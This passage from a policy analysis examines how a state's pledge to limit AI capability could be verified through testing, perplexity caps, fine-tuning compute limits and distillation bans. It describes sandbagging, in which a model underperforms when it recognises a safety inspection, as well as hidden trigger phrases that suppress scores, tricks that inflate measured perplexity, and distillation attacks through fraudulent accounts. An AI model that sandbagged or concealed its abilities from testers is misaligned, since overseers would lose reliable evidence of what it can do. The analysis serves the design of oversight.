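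The director could begin a run without knowing the outcome and still obey a stopping rule, because the rule depends on what the laboratory does after a test. Suppose the limit is a time horizon of four hours. The laboratory would have to pause and notify the regime when a saved copy reached two hours, and could continue only with the regime's consent. If a copy unexpectedly tested at five hours, the laboratory would breach the rule only by continuing the run, making extra copies or using the model.

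The safety margin has to cover errors in the test as well as any improvement between tests. If the margin were too small, the laboratory could often overshoot the limit, and a government could call each case an accident. After every overshoot, the regime could widen the margin and require the laboratory to surrender the model's weights.

### Getting the model to show what it can do

A test result depends on elicitation, the effort testers make to get a model to perform as well as it can. They can give the model tools, more time and many attempts, or train it further on the kind of task they want to measure. Seven of the twelve company policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* include commitments to elicitation.

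Companies usually have a commercial reason to get high scores from their models, but a state near its limit would want low ones. It could give testers a version that refuses dangerous requests, or train the model to answer badly unless the question contains a secret phrase.

Testers who have the weights can easily remove a model's refusals. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model for less than $200 of computation. A pledge should therefore require testers to measure the model without its refusals, since the state could remove them after the inspection. A hidden phrase is harder to find. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, suggest that auditors train the model further to bring out abilities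 that a developer has deliberately obscured. The auditors would need access to the weights and chips to do this.

Even if a laboratory is honest, its model may deliberately do worse than it could, which researchers call sandbagging. In its *Risk Report*, Anthropic treats sandbagging as a possible threat from its own models, though it thinks its safeguards would probably limit the harm. The company also says its assessment is limited because its models might have stronger hidden abilities, and might recognise tests more often, than it believes.

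Suppose the invented state's model completes 60% of a set of coding tasks when testers present them as ordinary work, but only 40% when they present them as a safety inspection. Inspectors who ran only the second version would underestimate the model's success rate on ordinary work by a third and might not notice. They could find the gap by presenting the same tasks both ways, unless the model detected that both were tests.

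Inspectors should treat a test result as a minimum estimate of what the model can do. A score above the limit is good evidence of a breach, provided the model had not seen the questions in training, but a score below it shows only that these testers, with these tools, did not get a higher score from the model. The pledge could specify a minimum effort for each test, such as a certain number of attempts, a budget for further training and full access to the weights.

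### Tests that stop measuring

Benchmarks also become less useful as models approach the maximum score. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam published that year on which guessing would have given 25%. GPT-4 reached 86.4% in 2023, and GPT-4.1 reached 90.2% in 2025. A model that answers correctly can't score much above 93%, because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors. A treaty that capped MMLU scores at 90% would have set its limit in a range where large gains in ability add only a point or two.

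As models improve, testers need harder tasks, which take a lot of skilled work to prepare. If METR wanted 50 new tasks of 27 hours each and had three skilled people attempt every one, the attempts would take about 4,000 hours, or two years of full-time work for one person. Kinniment and colleagues also found that the models usually match or beat the skilled people tested on METR's coding and optimisation tasks. Human time is then a less useful measure, because a model may do work that those people could not match however long they had.

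Both problems are worst at the frontier. The invented state's limit would be well below it, at a level where testers have had longer to develop and check their methods. Four-hour tasks are also much cheaper to prepare than 27-hour ones. If the pledge fixed the limit, testers could keep using the same kind of test for years, provided they replaced the questions often enough that no laboratory could train on them.

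Tools released later are a more serious problem for a fixed ceiling. Suppose the laboratory's model passes the four-hour test in January. In June a foreign company publishes a better program for running models as agents, which lets them plan, search and correct their own mistakes. With that program, the same weights might manage six-hour tasks. The laboratory would then hold a model above the limit, even though it has trained nothing since January.

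Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors state the conditions under which their findings hold and withdraw them when those conditions change. They warn that some findings may become misleading within days or weeks. For the pledge, this would mean retesting the model when a major new tool appears. It would be unfair to call the January training a breach, but the regime could restrict how the state uses the model from then on. The original test should also leave a margin for later gains in capability, perhaps by requiring the model to stay at or below half the limit.

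### Who may test a state's secret model

Outside testers can examine a public model through a customer account. If the invented state kept its model for its own ministries, testers would have to know the model existed and get the government's permission to examine it. A capability limit doesn't restrict anything that satellites or customs officers could detect, so the partners would depend on the chip register and site inspections to find a secret training run.

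Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies, and consider the top two not yet technically or organisationally feasible. Governments that distrust each other would need the highest level, at which auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. The researchers also estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on testing frontier AI for safety. Laws that keep certain data inside a country can stop foreign auditors from examining that country's models remotely.

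The best-established testers come largely from countries with leading developers or close ties to them. The AI Evaluator Forum, set up in 2025 to agree on common standards, began with eight organisations, all in the United States or Britain. The invented state might reasonably fear that such testers would carry its data and methods home. Companies have the same worry about outsiders. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers. METR could still publish its overall conclusions about risk.

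A pledge could use the same arrangement, with a small team that sees everything and reports only whether the model is above or below the limit. The partners would have to trust the team's verdict without seeing the evidence, so the state and its partners should each choose some of the team's members. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to place outside evaluators inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk staff. Evaluators who worked permanently at the national laboratory could test saved copies of a model during a training run, as well as finished models.

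Testers would need to keep their questions secret from the laboratory. A good test of help with biological weapons contains information that the regime would not want to give to the laboratory, and a laboratory that had seen the questions could train the model to fail them. Running the test on the laboratory's own machines would reveal the questions, so testers would need a computer that both sides trusted. Inspectors would also need one to re-run declared training. Testers should also compute a digital fingerprint of the weights file, so that a later inspection could confirm that the ministries use the model that was tested.

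### Perplexity as a limit

In late 2026 the leading companies debated perplexity, a measure that avoids some of these problems. It describes how well a model predicts text that it did not see in training. Suppose a passage consists of three tokens, and the model gives the correct ones probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, and the cube root of that is 1/4, so the model did as well as if it had given each correct token a probability of 1/4. Its perplexity is the reciprocal, 4. A better model that gave each correct token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2.

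Developers usually report the natural logarithm of this number, which they also call loss. The two models in the example would have losses of about 1.39 and 0.69, and a lower loss is better.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed the measure as a basis for shared safety standards. Developers would agree on a limit and not cross it until they had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. The post included OpenAI's own log-perplexity figures, which were about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics (overfeed.news, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post*, 2026). OpenAI measured these on its internal source code (KIberblick, *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen*, 2026).

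On 30 November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea and proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Developers would have to prove they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman called perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ". But *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that crossed it.

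Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit, which oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) summarises. Loss does not reflect what a model gains from reinforcement learning. Developers can alter the measured loss by changing how they train the model or format the test. A limit on loss would also push them towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

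Kaplan supported the first point with figures for OpenAI's models. The last column uses Anthropic's index of general capability, where higher is better.

| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher on the index. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models but scores below both o1 and o3. A loss limit of 0.89 would have banned GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

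Larsen and colleagues would still welcome a perplexity limit as one part of a larger system. They doubt that it could work alone for long, partly because further training may already be enough to turn an existing pre-trained model into a superhuman AI researcher. Companies would also keep discovering better pre-training methods while the limit was in force, and could advance very quickly if it ended.

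Limiting perplexity, which is calculated from a model's loss, has advantages for a pledging state. The laboratory can forecast a large training run's loss from smaller runs far more reliably than it can forecast an ability such as hacking. Inspectors can measure the loss of each saved copy quickly and automatically. A training method that lowers the loss also brings the model closer to the limit, even if it uses the same number of FLOP, so the limit would not need to be revised each time methods improved.

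It would be hard to agree on how to measure the loss. Models divide text into tokens in different ways, so their losses per token are not comparable, although testers could divide the total loss by the number of characters instead. A model trained mainly in the national language would also predict English text badly and look weaker than it was. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test set. For the invented state, the test set should include text in the national language, and the testers should keep all of it secret.

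Cheating would also be easy if the state ran the test itself. The laboratory could add a small program that halves the probability of every token and spreads the other half evenly over the whole vocabulary. This would roughly double the perplexity, so a model with a loss of 0.76 would score about 1.45, far worse than GPT-3.5. The model's most likely token would stay the same, and the laboratory could remove the program afterwards. Larsen and colleagues give a more extreme example, a model that never produces the letter Z and therefore has infinite perplexity. They expect competent auditors to notice such crude tricks, but not necessarily subtler ones.

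A perplexity limit between states that distrust each other could therefore work only if inspectors had the weights and ran the test themselves. It would then give useful early warning during a declared pre-training run. It would do little about the open-weight models on the state's servers, because other developers have already pre-trained them and the laboratory could go straight to reinforcement learning.

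## A limit on further training of existing frontier models

The invented state can get close to the frontier without pre-training any models. Its servers hold open-weight models that other developers trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP each, and the national laboratory can train them further with a small fraction of that compute. Drafters and regulators have proposed several limits on such further training, and for the strongest base models the highest limit is more than a thousand times the lowest.

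### What further training adds

Hacker and Holweg's *The regulation of fine-tuning* ranks the ways organisations adapt a model. The lightest are writing better instructions, changing a setting such as the randomness of the answers, and having the model consult a set of documents, none of which changes the model's weights. Fine-tuning changes the weights or trains a small add-on (an adapter) that runs alongside them. A pledge could sensibly draw the line at training any weights, because the laboratory's director always knows whether a project does so.

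Until recently, many researchers thought fine-tuning mostly brought out abilities a model already had. Pistillo and Villalobos took this view at the start of 2025. They showed that fine-tuning raised test scores in three model families while using less than a tenth of the computation of the original training, and argued that these gains were largest on narrow tasks.

Reinforcement learning has made that view hard to defend. In Anthropic's comparison of OpenAI's models, o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o on a general capability index, although the two had almost the same pre-training loss. Reinforcement learning probably explains much of o3's lead, though the figures don't isolate its effect.

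Companies rarely publish how much compute this training uses, but DeepSeek's models allow a rough estimate because the company made R1 from V3 largely through reinforcement learning. Scher and colleagues estimate that V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and R1 about 4 × 10²⁴. The difference is around 10²⁴ FLOP, but both figures are rounded, so the true difference could be several times lower. Even 10²⁴ FLOP would take the invented state's chips only 2.3 days. The laboratory would probably spend much longer collecting hard problems with answers that a program can check.

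### Four rules

The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues forbids any further-training run above 10²³ FLOP. It treats all training of a model that existed before the agreement as further training, so the laboratory could not claim the higher limit for new models by calling its work "continued pre-training". The limit is there because many strong models are already public, and governments can stop large modifications to them even though they can't stop people from using them. The invented state's chips would reach the cap in 5.6 hours.

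The other three rules determine who has legal duties, and exceeding the limit is lawful. Pistillo and Villalobos would count fine-tuning towards a legal threshold once its computation exceeds 15% of that used to train the original model.

Under the European Commission's (2025) guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model normally becomes the "provider" of a new model if the modification uses more than one third of the computation used to train the original. The company must then document the change and, if the original model posed systemic risk, assess and reduce the new model's risks. The Commission's *General FAQ* calls this a high threshold that most fine-tuning will not reach. It adds that the guidelines are not legally binding, although the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

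California's vetoed SB 1047 set a fixed threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ operations for fine-tuning. The bill's text in AGORA, a database of AI laws, covers fine-tuning only if it also costs more than $10 million and the original model took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train (*Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, 2024).

The table applies the four rules to a base model the size of DeepSeek-R1 and to a much larger one.

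| Rule | Limit | Base of 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Base of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Adds successive runs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²³ FLOP | 10²³ | 10²³ | No |
| Pistillo and Villalobos | 15% of the original | 6 × 10²³ | 7.5 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| European Commission | One third of the original | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.7 × 10²⁶ | Not stated |
| SB 1047 | 3 × 10²⁵ operations | Does not apply | 3 × 10²⁵ | Not stated |

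If the step from V3 to R1 took 5 × 10²³ FLOP, it would have used five times the MIRI cap. It would have been right at the 15% threshold, since 15% of V3's 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP is also about 5 × 10²³, and well below the Commission's one-third threshold. Three of the four rules might therefore have let a state turn an ordinary chatbot into one of the best reasoning models of early 2025.

### Where the 15% comes from

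Pistillo and Villalobos asked how much extra training a model needs before anyone can be confident that it has improved. They used data from the "Chinchilla" study of 2022, which compared the prediction errors of language models of many sizes. The errors had a standard deviation of about 1%, so a drop of 2%, or two standard deviations, is very unlikely to be chance. On the scaling curve they use, the error falls as computation rises:

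error ∝ computation^(−0.15)

A 2% drop therefore takes 14.4% more computation, which they round up to 15% to avoid false alarms.

The arithmetic is correct, but it gives only the smallest improvement distinguishable from noise in pre-training. Drafters of a pledge need to know how much training makes a model dangerous. Prediction error is also a poor measure of the effect of reinforcement learning. The losses of GPT-4o and o3 differ by about 0.2%, a tenth of the smallest difference detectable under the 15% rule. On the same curve, a change that small corresponds to about 1.3% more computation. A drafter who looked only at prediction error would conclude that the two models were almost the same.

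The rule also leaves a gap just below any fixed threshold. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and then adds 14%. The total is 1.026 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but the extra training doesn't count, so the model is still treated as below a threshold of 10²⁶. The overshoot is under 3%, which hardly matters for a law on reporting.

Large base models are the main problem for a pledge. If the invented state obtained a model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, it could add up to 7.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP before the further training counted under the pledge. That is 75 times the MIRI limit for new models and 750 times its limit for further training. Using that much compute would occupy all of the state's chips for almost six months.

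Pistillo and Villalobos expected their rule to affect only large organisations, because adding 15% to a 10²⁶ FLOP training run would cost over $15 million. That expectation doesn't hold for smaller base models. At MIRI's figure of around a million dollars per 10²⁴ FLOP, adding 15% to a model like DeepSeek-R1 would cost about $600,000.

### A share of the original or a fixed amount

The European Commission has a good argument for setting the limit as a share of the original model's training compute. Training a model on a billion tokens of medical text takes ten times as much compute if the model has ten times as many parameters, so a fixed compute cap would let the owner of a small model train it on far more text than the owner of a large one. A share treats them alike, which is fair to companies that compete in the same market.

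That inequality is useful in a pledge because a larger base model is usually closer to the frontier, which gives the partners more reason to worry about what the state adds to it. With 10²³ FLOP, the laboratory could train a model like DeepSeek-V3 on about 450 billion tokens, but a model ten times as large on only 45 billion. A percentage cap would give the state its largest allowance on the most capable models.

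A company cannot calculate the share without knowing the base model's training compute, which developers often keep secret. If it can neither find out nor estimate that figure, the Commission's fallback threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a base model that poses systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other. With the 5 × 10²⁶ model, a company that knew the figure could use 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP before it became a provider, while one that could not estimate it would become a provider at 3.3 × 10²⁴, a fiftieth of that. The Commission also accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%, which would give a laboratory bound by a pledge an incentive to choose a high estimate for the base model.

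*SB 1047 Is Weakened*, by thezvi, quotes an earlier version of California's SB 1047, under which a model no longer counted as a mere derivative once its fine-tuning exceeded 25% of the original computation. By June 2024 the bill instead used a fixed threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ operations, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024). A fixed threshold becomes relatively stricter as models grow, because 3 × 10²⁵ is 30% of a base of 10²⁶ operations but 6% of a base of 5 × 10²⁶.

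A pledge could copy that structure but would need a different number. The invented state's chips would need 70 days to reach 3 × 10²⁵, and its open-weight models are too small for the rule to apply. The condition on cost would also weaken the rule as computing got cheaper. The bill defines fine-tuning as adjusting a model's weights "by exposing it to additional data". A lawyer could argue that this leaves out reinforcement learning, in which the model mostly learns from its own attempts. The MIRI draft avoids this problem by naming reinforcement learning in its definition of a training run.

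### Adding up successive runs

Only Pistillo and Villalobos explicitly add runs together, counting fine-tuning "in one instance or in the aggregate". This matters a great deal for a percentage limit, because if each run could add 14% to the total so far, ten runs would multiply the total by 3.7.

The MIRI cap applies to each run separately, although inspectors could refuse another large run in a series. Runs below 10²² FLOP don't have to be reported, so a laboratory could carry out a hundred runs of 9.9 × 10²¹ FLOP on the same model and add almost 10²⁴ FLOP of training without telling anyone.

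The Commission's guidelines treat everything the original developer does to a model as part of one life cycle, but they have no rule for several outsiders who modify it in turn. If three ministries modify a model one after another and each adds 30% of the original computation, together they add 90% without any of them crossing the one-third threshold. SB 1047's definitions have no rule for successive runs either.

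The simplest remedy is to count all the compute used to train each base model further, regardless of who does the training. The count would start when the model enters the country and would never reset. If the laboratory used 8 × 10²² FLOP and gave the result to a university, the university would have 2 × 10²² FLOP left under a cap of 10²³. A permanent count would be bearable because developers keep publishing stronger base models, and each new one would start its own count.

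An account of this kind also has to cover merging. The laboratory could make five copies of a model, train each on a different subject with 9 × 10²² FLOP, and then average their weights, which involves no training. The Commission requires developers to include the computation behind every set of weights they combined when they calculate a model's cumulative total. Under the same rule, the merged model's total would be 4.5 × 10²³ FLOP, well over the cap, and the director would know this before the merge.

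Some developers also let customers fine-tune a closed model over the internet, using the customer's examples while the developer keeps the weights. The Commission notes that which of them counts as the modifier may depend on who controls the weights. A pledge should count any training that the state orders, wherever it happens. Otherwise, the laboratory could pay a foreign company to exceed the cap.

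### A total ban or a cap

A total ban on further training would be easier to check than a cap. The weights of an open model are public, so inspectors could compute a digital fingerprint of the copy on a ministry's server and compare it with the fingerprint of the published file. Any difference would breach a total ban, but under a cap the two sides could still argue about how much computation the change took.

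But the ban would stop a lot of harmless work. Training a model like DeepSeek-V3 on a billion tokens of medical text takes about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or under four hours on 16 H100s. Adapting it to the national language with 100 billion tokens takes about 2 × 10²² FLOP, or a little over an hour on all of the state's chips. The ban would also cover teaching a model to refuse requests for help with weapons. Testers use further training to bring out a model's hidden abilities, so the regime's inspectors would need an exemption.

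The exemptions in the MIRI draft cover safety evaluations as well as medical technology, and some exempt runs may exceed the normal limits. Exemptions by purpose are risky for general-purpose models. A laboratory that used reinforcement learning to make a model better at difficult diagnoses might also make it better at planning and programming. It would be safer to permit small projects of any kind and review large ones individually.

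Hacker and Holweg suggest combining a limit on computation with a check on whether a change to the model creates a new risk or increases an old one. They also recommend keeping the base version, so that testers can tell whether a fault comes from the original or from the customisation. Inspectors could run the same tests on both versions of the diagnostic model. A large improvement in programming ability would be a reason to refuse the exemption.

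A cap of 10²³ FLOP would allow all three ordinary projects, but it may also allow too much reinforcement learning. For a model like DeepSeek-V3, generating a token and then training on it takes about 3 × 10¹¹ operations, so 10²³ would be enough for about 34 million attempts of 10,000 tokens each. Nobody can say in general how much a model would gain from that much training. The drafters could lower the cap to 3 × 10²² and still allow the language project.

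### Why small runs are hard to see

A further-training run of 10²³ FLOP takes about 28,000 chip-hours, or 0.8% of what the state's chips provide in a month. Inspectors who could explain 99% of all chip use still could not rule out such a run. A secret site could complete it in 90 days with only 13 H100s, drawing about 13 kilowatts, roughly as much as two home electric-car chargers.

The MIRI draft's rule on clusters allows groups of up to 16 H100s to go unmonitored, and a group of that size would reach the limit for further training in 73 days. Memory would be an obstacle, since training a large model normally takes several times as much memory as storing its weights. Training an adapter takes much less.

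Koopmanschap and Barten explain that such sites are harder to find when they are smaller, because more buildings could house them and fewer employees leave fewer traces. Monitoring at declared sites is less affected, because inspectors can watch each chip however small the forbidden run is. Even there, reinforcement learning is difficult to recognise from outside, because the chips spend much of their time generating attempts at tasks, which looks like ordinary inference for users.

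Records would help more than measurements. For runs above 10²² FLOP, the MIRI draft already requires detailed records in advance, and the regime can also ask for saved copies of the model. A cumulative total would require a short entry for each smaller run as well, listing the fingerprints of the weights before and after training, the chips used and the hours. Inspectors could then follow a model from the published file to the version a ministry uses. If a file had no entry, somebody would have trained or imported it without declaring it. Inspectors would have to list every file that the running program loads, because an adapter can change a model's behaviour without changing the main file's fingerprint.

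Small runs are easier to inspect in one respect, because inspectors can repeat the whole run instead of a sample. A run of 10²² FLOP takes less than a day on 128 H100s, so inspectors could pick a recorded run at random, repeat it, and check whether it produces the same model. The regime would still need a computer that both sides trust.

None of these checks would catch a copy that the laboratory trained on a few unregistered chips and never ran on a declared machine. The state couldn't offer the copy to its hospitals or schools without exposing it, but a dozen chips would be enough to run it for a small intelligence unit.

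## A ban on distilling frontier models

A cap on further training limits how much computation the invented state's laboratory may use to train a model, but not where the training examples come from. If a frontier model writes them, a training run far below the cap can still make the laboratory's model much more capable. Closing this loophole requires a separate rule on distillation, which means training a student model on a teacher model's outputs.

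The pledge only needs to stop distillation from frontier models, and a ban on all distillation would also block ordinary uses. Developers routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones for customers, and Anthropic accepts in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that this is legitimate. A hospital in the invented state might also distil a permitted model into one that runs on a single machine.

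### How a student learns from a teacher

To make a model that is better at mathematics, the laboratory might collect a few hundred thousand problems, have the teacher solve them, discard the solutions that fail an automated check, and train the student to reproduce the rest. How much the student learns from each solution depends on the laboratory's access to the teacher.

With an ordinary customer account, the laboratory gets only the teacher model's text. The student is trained on the token the teacher produced at each point, without information about which other tokens were nearly as likely.

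Some accounts also provide output probabilities, though often only the highest few. Suppose a sentence begins "Take the tablets with", and the teacher gives "water" a probability of 0.6, "food" 0.3 and "milk" 0.1. The text would contain only one of these words. A student that is trained on all three probabilities can learn them directly, by reducing this sum over the possible tokens:

loss = −Σ (teacher's probability × ln of student's probability)

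If the student starts with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, the loss is about 0.97. It falls to its minimum, about 0.90, when they match the teacher's. From text alone, the student would need many similar sentences to learn the same proportions.

If the laboratory has the teacher's weights, it can run the model on its own chips, read every probability the model outputs and generate as much text as it likes. No outside company sees the questions. The laboratory already has this kind of access to the open-weight models on the state's servers.

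Some model outputs are more useful for distillation than others. Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer, and OpenAI shows its customers only a summary of that work. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, compared student models trained on the exact reasoning with student models trained on summaries. Those trained on the exact reasoning did better on coding and defensive security work, according to *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026).

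A frontier model can also help train another model by grading its answers. Anthropic alleges that the Chinese company DeepSeek had Claude, Anthropic's model, score answers against a set of criteria. Such scores could guide another model's reinforcement learning. A ban only on training with copied answers would not cover this.

### How much computation it saves

The older evidence comes from a mixture of small and medium-sized models. The table gives examples that Pistillo and Villalobos collected.

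| Student | Teacher | Reported saving |
|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | BERT | 40% smaller |
| TinyBERT | BERT | 7.5 times smaller |
| Orca | ChatGPT and GPT-4 | About a tenth of ChatGPT's computation |
| MiniMA | LLaMA2-7B | About a fiftieth of the computation |

From such cases they assumed that a student could match its teacher with as little as a tenth of the computation. But some of the figures compare the sizes of the models, and others compare the computation used to train them. In another experiment they cite, the best students needed 60% less computation than models trained without a teacher, which is only a 2.5-fold reduction.

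*Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge and colleagues, 2025), by researchers mostly at Apple, predicts a student's error from the student's size, the amount of training text and the teacher's own error. If a teacher already exists, distillation beats ordinary training up to a certain amount of computation, which rises with the student's size. If a developer also has to train the teacher and wants only one student, ordinary training is usually better. So distillation saves computation mainly when somebody else has already trained the teacher, as is the case for the pledging state.

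The last step in training a reasoning model can take few resources when it is done by distillation. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, it also trained several smaller open-weight models on about 800,000 examples prepared while making R1. One of them, with 32 billion parameters, solved 72.6% of the problems in an American mathematics competition, compared with 79.8% for R1. DeepSeek also trained the same base model with large-scale reinforcement learning and no teacher, and that version solved 47%.

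If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens and DeepSeek trained on them twice, the training took about 1.6 × 10²¹ FLOP. The invented state's chips could do that in about five minutes. The run would use a sixth of the computation that triggers monitoring under the MIRI draft and about a sixtieth of the draft's cap on further training.

*s1: Simple test-time scaling* (Muennighoff and colleagues, 2025) needed even less. The researchers trained another 32-billion-parameter model on 1,000 worked solutions from a Google model. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, the largest cluster that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored. The model went from solving about a quarter of the problems in the same competition to solving about half.

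Both results depended on base models that had already learned a lot of mathematics, and they are weak evidence about other subjects. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande and colleagues, 2023) found that students of ChatGPT picked up its style much better than its factual accuracy. A student normally ends up somewhat behind its teacher in general ability.

A student model can surpass its teacher, though. Pistillo and Villalobos cite reinforcement-learning experiments in which students did so with two to five times less computation than training from scratch would have taken. The laboratory could also use several teachers, train only on their correct answers, and continue with reinforcement learning once the student had caught up.

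### Four possible rules

Pistillo and Villalobos propose two rules. The first covers every student model whose teacher is above the limit, however little computation the student's own training used. If a pledge set the limit at 10²⁴ FLOP, the leading commercial models would all be above it. Developers often keep secret how much computation they used in training, so the pledge should presume that a commercial model is above the limit unless its developer shows otherwise.

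This rule doesn't cover a student trained on another student's answers. Suppose the laboratory distils a frontier model into a student using 5 × 10²² FLOP, and a university then trains a second student on the first one's answers. The second student's teacher is far below the limit, so the rule doesn't apply. To close this gap, drafters would have to treat any model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model when it is used as a teacher.

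Their other rule lowers the limit about tenfold for students, so the pledge would allow any distilled model 10²³ FLOP. A chain of distillations would gain nothing, because every student in it would face the same limit. But if the estimate above is right, DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student would use only a sixtieth of that limit. No single reduction factor works, because the compute that distillation saves depends so much on the base model, the subject and the teacher.

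Drafters could instead add the teacher's training computation to the student's. A student that used 10²² FLOP and learned from a teacher of 5 × 10²⁶ would count as slightly more than 5 × 10²⁶. This fits the finding by Busbridge and colleagues that distillation takes little computation mainly because someone else has already trained the teacher. The rule also covers students with several teachers that are each below the limit. Three teachers of 4 × 10²³ FLOP, for example, would put any student over a limit of 10²⁴. In a chain of distillations, each student's total would include the total of the model before it. The weakness is that the total doesn't reflect how much the student learned, so a model trained on fifty of a teacher's sample letters to patients would have about the same total as one trained on a billion tokens of its expert reasoning.

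A ban on collecting a frontier model's outputs in bulk avoids the need to count FLOP. The laboratory's director knows whether it is collecting them, and the company that serves the model often knows too. But it is hard to set a limit on how much collection to allow. If 10,000 civil servants each asked a foreign model ten questions a day, they would produce 800,000 exchanges in eight working days, as many as the examples DeepSeek used. The law might also require the ministries to keep those exchanges as official records. It makes more sense to forbid training on the outputs and treat unexplained collection as evidence of such training.

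Such a ban must also cover outputs that others collected. Direct extraction may be simple enough to stop, but *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) calls buying conversations from third parties an elusive route. A state that bought a collection of these conversations would never appear in the developer's records.

#### A hidden teacher

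Pistillo and Villalobos describe a developer that trains a teacher above the limit, never releases it, and distils it into a student below the limit. In the invented state, training that teacher would itself be a breach. But if the laboratory deleted it afterwards, inspectors would find only a student whose own computation looked lawful. None of the four rules helps if nobody knows the teacher existed. No outside company would have served it, so the partners would have to rely on chip records to find the original run.

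A state can also hide its use of a foreign teacher model by reaching it through accounts in other people's names. The bulk-collection rule handles this case best because the developer still sees the requests, even if it doesn't know who sent them.

#### AI-written text on the web

A model can also learn from frontier models unintentionally, by training on text they wrote. The marketing firm Graphite estimated in 2025 that about half of the new English-language articles in its sample were mainly AI-written, although AI-text detectors make mistakes. The rule on teachers above the limit, read literally, would then cover nearly every new model. Adding up the teachers' computation would be impossible, because nobody could list the models that had written the text.

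Applying the ban only above a minimum share of AI-written text would not solve this, because a threshold high enough to permit training on ordinary web text would also permit deliberate distillation. Suppose AI had written 1% of the 10 trillion tokens that the laboratory uses for its national-language model. That would be 100 billion tokens, 25 times as many as in the distillation set of 800,000 examples.

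The rule therefore has to depend on how the laboratory obtained the text. It could forbid training on text, probabilities or grades that anyone obtained from a frontier model to train another model, and on the outputs of student models made that way. General web text would be exempt. The regime could approve harmless projects, such as using a frontier model to write examples in the national language. An exemption for small datasets would be risky, given how much 1,000 solutions improved the student model in the experiment by Muennighoff and colleagues.

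### The clause New York removed

New York briefly had a rule of this kind. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million. It also covered models distilled from them if the computation for distillation cost more than $5 million, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026). At MIRI's rough price of a million dollars per 10²⁴ FLOP, the $5 million threshold was about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the 32-billion-parameter students described above would have been far below it.

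The Act's definition of distillation was also narrow. According to Skadden, the term meant a supervised technique that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with similar or equivalent capabilities. This would not cover training a model as large as the original, and arguably would not cover training a model by reinforcement learning on another model's grades.

The Act as finally amended no longer covers distilled models as a separate category. Hochul signed the new version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) confirms that the amendment removed the distillation clause and kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Under New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), developers add up computation as they do under California's SB 53. A student model is still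 covered if its own total exceeds 10²⁶ operations, but the definition does not add the computation of a separate teacher model.

### Evidence held by foreign companies

Inspectors in the invented state would have little to find. Four billion tokens of text take up about 16 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick, and would cost $40,000 at an assumed price of $10 per million tokens. Ansari notes that the EU, the United States and Britain have no independent technical way to check that developers haven't used distillation to get around computation thresholds. The company that serves the teacher model has much of the evidence in its records of who held the accounts, how they paid, where they connected from and what they asked.

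Companies began to publish conclusions from such records in 2026. In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of extracting Claude's abilities through more than 16 million exchanges and about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. It also alleged that when it released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

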